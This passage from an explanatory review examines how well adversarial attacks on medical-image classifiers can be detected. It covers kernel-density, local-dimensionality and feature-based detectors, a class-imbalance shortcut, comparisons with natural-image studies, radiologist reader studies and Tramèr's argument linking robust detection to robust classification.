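Ma and colleagues found that medical images are easier to attack than natural images, but that the attacks are also easier to detect. They trained detectors, small classifiers that use the diagnostic network's internal features to decide whether someone has tampered with an image. Two of the four kinds of detector had an AUC above 98% in every medical test (50% would be guessing). The earlier results they cite for natural images were often below 80% for some attacks.

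### Four detectors on three kinds of image

Ma and colleagues ran FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW on the test images that their networks had classified correctly. They used about 80% of the test set to train the detectors and the rest to evaluate them.

The simplest detector is a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. It takes as input the deep features, the 128 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. A second version first rounds these features to coarser values.

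The kernel-density detector comes from Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They reasoned that an attack pushes an image out of its own class without placing it among real images of the wrong class. The detector therefore measures how crowded the image's surroundings are:

K(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) is the image's deep features, the xᵢ are the n training images of the class the network predicted, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. With σ = 1 and two training images at distances 0.5 and 1, the density is 0.57. At distances 2 and 3, it is 0.009, which suggests an attack.

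The last detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality, introduced for this purpose by Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. It estimates how many directions the data spread in around an image, from the distances r₁ to r_k to its k nearest neighbours:

LID = −[ (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a value of 1.7, while neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. An attacked image tends to have a high value because it lies slightly off the surface that real images occupy and has no close neighbours. The detector computes one value for each layer of the network.

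| Detector (AUC) | Retinal, FGSM | Retinal, PGD | X-ray, FGSM | X-ray, PGD | Dermoscopy, FGSM | Dermoscopy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.29% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Deep features | 99.97% | 100.00% | 99.97% | 100.00% | 98.65% | 99.48% |
| Rounded deep features | 98.87% | 99.91% | 87.63% | 92.07% | 86.53% | 95.45% |
| Local dimensionality | 94.20% | 99.52% | 78.40% | 95.20% | 64.83% | 92.72% |

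How easy detection was depended on the method. Detection based on local dimensionality did little better than guessing on skin lesion images attacked with FGSM, although the evaluation set had only 107 dermoscopy images. Ma and colleagues also report AUCs of 100% for detectors trained on one attack and tested on the others, but they used the same source images for training and testing, so those scores don't show how the detectors would do on new patients.

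### Unbalanced classes give the detector a shortcut

A successful attack on a two-class network swaps its answers. Suppose the network correctly classifies 90 healthy images and 10 diseased ones. After a successful attack on every image, it calls the 90 healthy ones diseased and the 10 diseased ones healthy. A detector that flagged every "diseased" answer as an attack would catch 90% of the attacked images and wrongly flag 10% of the clean ones, for an AUC of 90%, without finding any trace of tampering.

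The chest X-rays were far more unbalanced than that. By the earlier reconstruction, about 99% of the correctly classified ones were healthy, so this rule would have an AUC of about 99%. Its AUC would be about 82% on dermoscopy and, by similar arithmetic, roughly 85% on retinal photographs. These estimates assume that the clean images in the detection test were the ones Ma and colleagues attacked.

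The deep features determine the network's answer, so a detector trained on them could learn to use the predicted class as a shortcut for detecting attacks. The near-perfect X-ray scores are therefore weak evidence that attacks leave distinctive traces. The retinal and dermoscopy results are stronger evidence, because detectors using kernel density and deep features scored well above what the shortcut alone could achieve. In a balanced ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10, the predicted class is almost useless for detecting an attack.

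### Changes outside the lesion

Ma and colleagues argue that attacks on medical images are easy to detect because the perturbations affect wide areas outside the lesion. In their Grad-CAM maps, an attack on a photograph of a cat moved the network's focus from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. On medical images, the focus moved from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. Clean medical images activate only a small region of the network's later layers, so the researchers argue that even a slight distortion elsewhere stands out more than it would among the wider activations of a photograph.

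The second part of this explanation is more convincing than the first. FGSM changes nearly every pixel of any image, so a perturbation that extends beyond the lesion isn't unique to medical images. The network's response could differ, however, and the larger relative changes in activation that Yao and colleagues measured on medical images are consistent with this. The standardised appearance of scans might also keep clean features close together, making outliers easier to spot.

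The maps themselves are weaker evidence, since Ma and colleagues show only a few and Wasserman's ResNet-50 maps stayed the same under attack.

### Were the natural-image detectors tested in the same way?

Ma and colleagues ran no detectors on natural images. They cite figures from Feinman and colleagues and from Ma, Li and colleagues, who used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Both studies used small convolutional networks with ten classes rather than ResNet-50s, and neither included ImageNet. The next table compares the AUCs from Ma, Li and colleagues with the medical ones.

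| Detector and attack | Retinal | X-ray | Dermoscopy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, one-step attack | 100.00% | 99.29% | 100.00% | 78.12% | 64.92% | 70.39% |
| Kernel density, BIM stopped at the first error | – | – | – | 98.14% | 68.38% | 77.18% |
| Kernel density, BIM with fixed steps | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 98.61% | 98.70% | 99.57% |
| Local dimensionality, one-step attack | 94.20% | 78.40% | 64.83% | 96.89% | 82.38% | 97.61% |
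| Local dimensionality, BIM with fixed steps | 99.63% | 96.92% | 95.37% | 99.83% | 99.78% | 99.72% |

The low natural-image scores for BIM come from a version that stops as soon as the network makes a mistake. Ma and colleagues used a fixed number of steps on medical images, and that version was almost as easy to detect on natural images as on medical ones. With local dimensionality, every natural dataset scored higher than every medical one under fixed-step BIM, and under the one-step attack only the retinal photographs scored higher than at least one natural dataset. The clear medical advantage in the table is for kernel density under the one-step attack, a gap of more than 20 points.

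Some of that gap could come from differences in how the detectors were tested. Both natural-image studies mixed randomly noisy images in with the clean ones, and the detector had to avoid flagging those too. Ma and colleagues describe no such images in their medical tests. But the noisy images probably made little difference on CIFAR-10. Feinman and colleagues found that 70.1% of FGSM images had a lower density than their clean originals, and 69.6% had a lower density than noisy copies with the same amount of change.

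The perturbation sizes don't match either. On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues' FGSM attack had an average L2 size of 2.74, or about 13/255 per pixel value. Ma and colleagues don't restate the perturbation limit for their detection tests, but their attack experiments went no higher than 5/255. Larger perturbations are usually easier to detect, so if the sizes were equal, the gap in detection rates in favour of medical images might be wider.

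How easily an attack is detected may depend on how far it goes beyond the smallest change that works. In Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, BIM typically needed a change of about 2/255 to cause an error, while the fixed-step version continued to about 10/255. The AUC of their combined detector, which used density and a measure of the network's uncertainty, rose from 81% for the smaller change to 95% for the larger one. If Ma and colleagues used 1/255 for detection, their attacks on the X-ray network had more than three times the budget that was already enough to cause errors on nearly every image. Attacks on a fragile network could then look easy to detect simply because a fixed budget takes them so far past the decision boundary. Nobody has tested this by giving medical and natural images the same overshoot.

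### Detection depends on the size of the change

*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, the 2023 follow-up by Joel and colleagues, tested detection at several perturbation sizes. Two of the detectors, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, took the images themselves as input. The other three were simpler classifiers that used features from a DenseNet. Joel and colleagues trained all five on clean images and BIM attacks, then measured how often they correctly labelled an image as clean or attacked. The table gives their accuracy against PGD at perturbation sizes of 0.004 (about 1/255) and 0.008.

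| Detector | CT, 0.004 | CT, 0.008 | Mammogram, 0.004 | Mammogram, 0.008 | MRI, 0.004 | MRI, 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| DenseNet | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 80.5% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.1% | 96.9% | 75.6% | 84.2% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| Support vector machine | 92.6% | 96.2% | 74.4% | 82.0% | 83.9% | 84.1% |
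| Random forest | 90.6% | 95.8% | 67.1% | 78.9% | 86.9% | 97.9% |

Detection accuracy never fell when the perturbation doubled, and it rose a lot for some detectors. The best detector also depended on the type of scan, and logistic regression outperformed ResNet on MRI. The classes were balanced, so swapping the answers would not have given the detectors a shortcut.

Joel and colleagues note that smaller perturbations can escape detection but do less harm. The harm can still be large, though. By the earlier estimate, PGD at 0.002 reversed more than 90% of answers on CT and mammograms.

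They also measured how detection affects diagnostic accuracy. On an equal mix of clean and attacked images, removing the images that ResNet flagged raised accuracy from about 50% to 75.63% on CT and 76.43% on mammograms, practically the same as the classifiers' accuracy on clean images. On MRI, accuracy reached only 74.07%, compared with 92.4% on clean images, and adversarial training did better at 87.88%. They repeat the claim that attacks on medical images are easier to detect than other attacks, but they cite earlier work for it and tested no natural images.

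*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a more recent method that needs no trained detector. It adds a little random noise to an image and measures how much the network's output changes. The output barely changes for a clean image, but for an attacked image it tends to move back towards the original class. In tests on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, with three networks and four attacks, the method caught 94.8% of attacked images on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs with a ResNet.

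Those averages leave out attacks that failed to change the model's answer. When Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska kept all 624 test X-rays, including those where the attack failed, detection for the ResNet was 86.1%. This study doesn't compare the results with natural images either.

### Can radiologists spot the images?

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, asked five breast-imaging radiologists to pick out fake mammograms. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, created the fakes by inserting cancerous tissue into normal mammograms or removing it from cancerous ones. The fakes made a diagnostic network misclassify 69.1% of the cases it had first classified correctly.

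The radiologists looked at real images, then judged a mixture that was half real and half fake. After that, they studied 100 real images beside their altered versions and judged a new mixture.

| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes identified, before training | Fakes identified, after | Real images recognised, before | Real images recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
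| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Overall accuracy averaged 64% both before and after the training, which Zhou and colleagues nonetheless consider promising. Two readers found more fakes afterwards, and one of them also labelled many more real images as fake.

We can learn little from these results about the other attacks in the literature. A small pixel perturbation leaves the anatomy unchanged, so a radiologist who reads the scan may notice that the network's diagnosis doesn't fit. The generated mammograms show the false diagnosis, so the radiologist has no such mismatch to notice. Entirely synthetic X-rays are even less like perturbed scans. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Des radios générées par IA bien difficiles à repérer*, 41% of radiologists in an international study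 noticed them unprompted, and those who had been warned sorted 70% to 75% of images correctly.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran a blinded test of pixel perturbations on pathology images. Observers began to notice the attacks at about 48/255 for a ResNet and 33/255 for a vision transformer. The ResNet had failed on kidney cancer at 0.38/255, less than a hundredth of the visible amount. The threshold is probably much lower on X-rays, where Bortsova and colleagues could faintly see changes of 2.5/255. Software can detect attacks better than people can. Joel and colleagues cite a study in which a detector greatly outperformed specialists on chest X-rays and retinal photographs.

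### What easy detection implies about vulnerability

A network that fails at a perturbation of 1/255 is no more robust because a detector could flag the attack. Detection protects patients only if the hospital runs the detector and someone acts on its warnings. False alarms also matter, because attacks are presumably rare. If 10 scans in 10,000 were attacked, a detector with Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's average rates would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 300 clean scans.

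These medical detectors were also tested only against attacks that were not designed to evade them. Later work on other detectors found that such defences can fail completely against attacks that are designed to do so, which means high scores in the ordinary tests do not guarantee security.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to every attack up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2. If the detector accepts an image, the classifier uses the label the detector assigns. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 for one the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search can succeed because an image perturbed by at most ε/2 has its clean original within that range. Any image it finds is at most ε from the original, where a robust detector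 never accepts a wrong label. The search would take far too long in practice, but it shows that such a classifier exists.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. For medical images, robust detection at 1/255 would mean that a classifier could withstand changes of about 0.5/255, which already caused the undefended networks of Ma and colleagues to fail on most images. Such detection would therefore be evidence against the idea that medical images are inherently fragile, and would suggest that more of the vulnerability comes from how developers train the networks.
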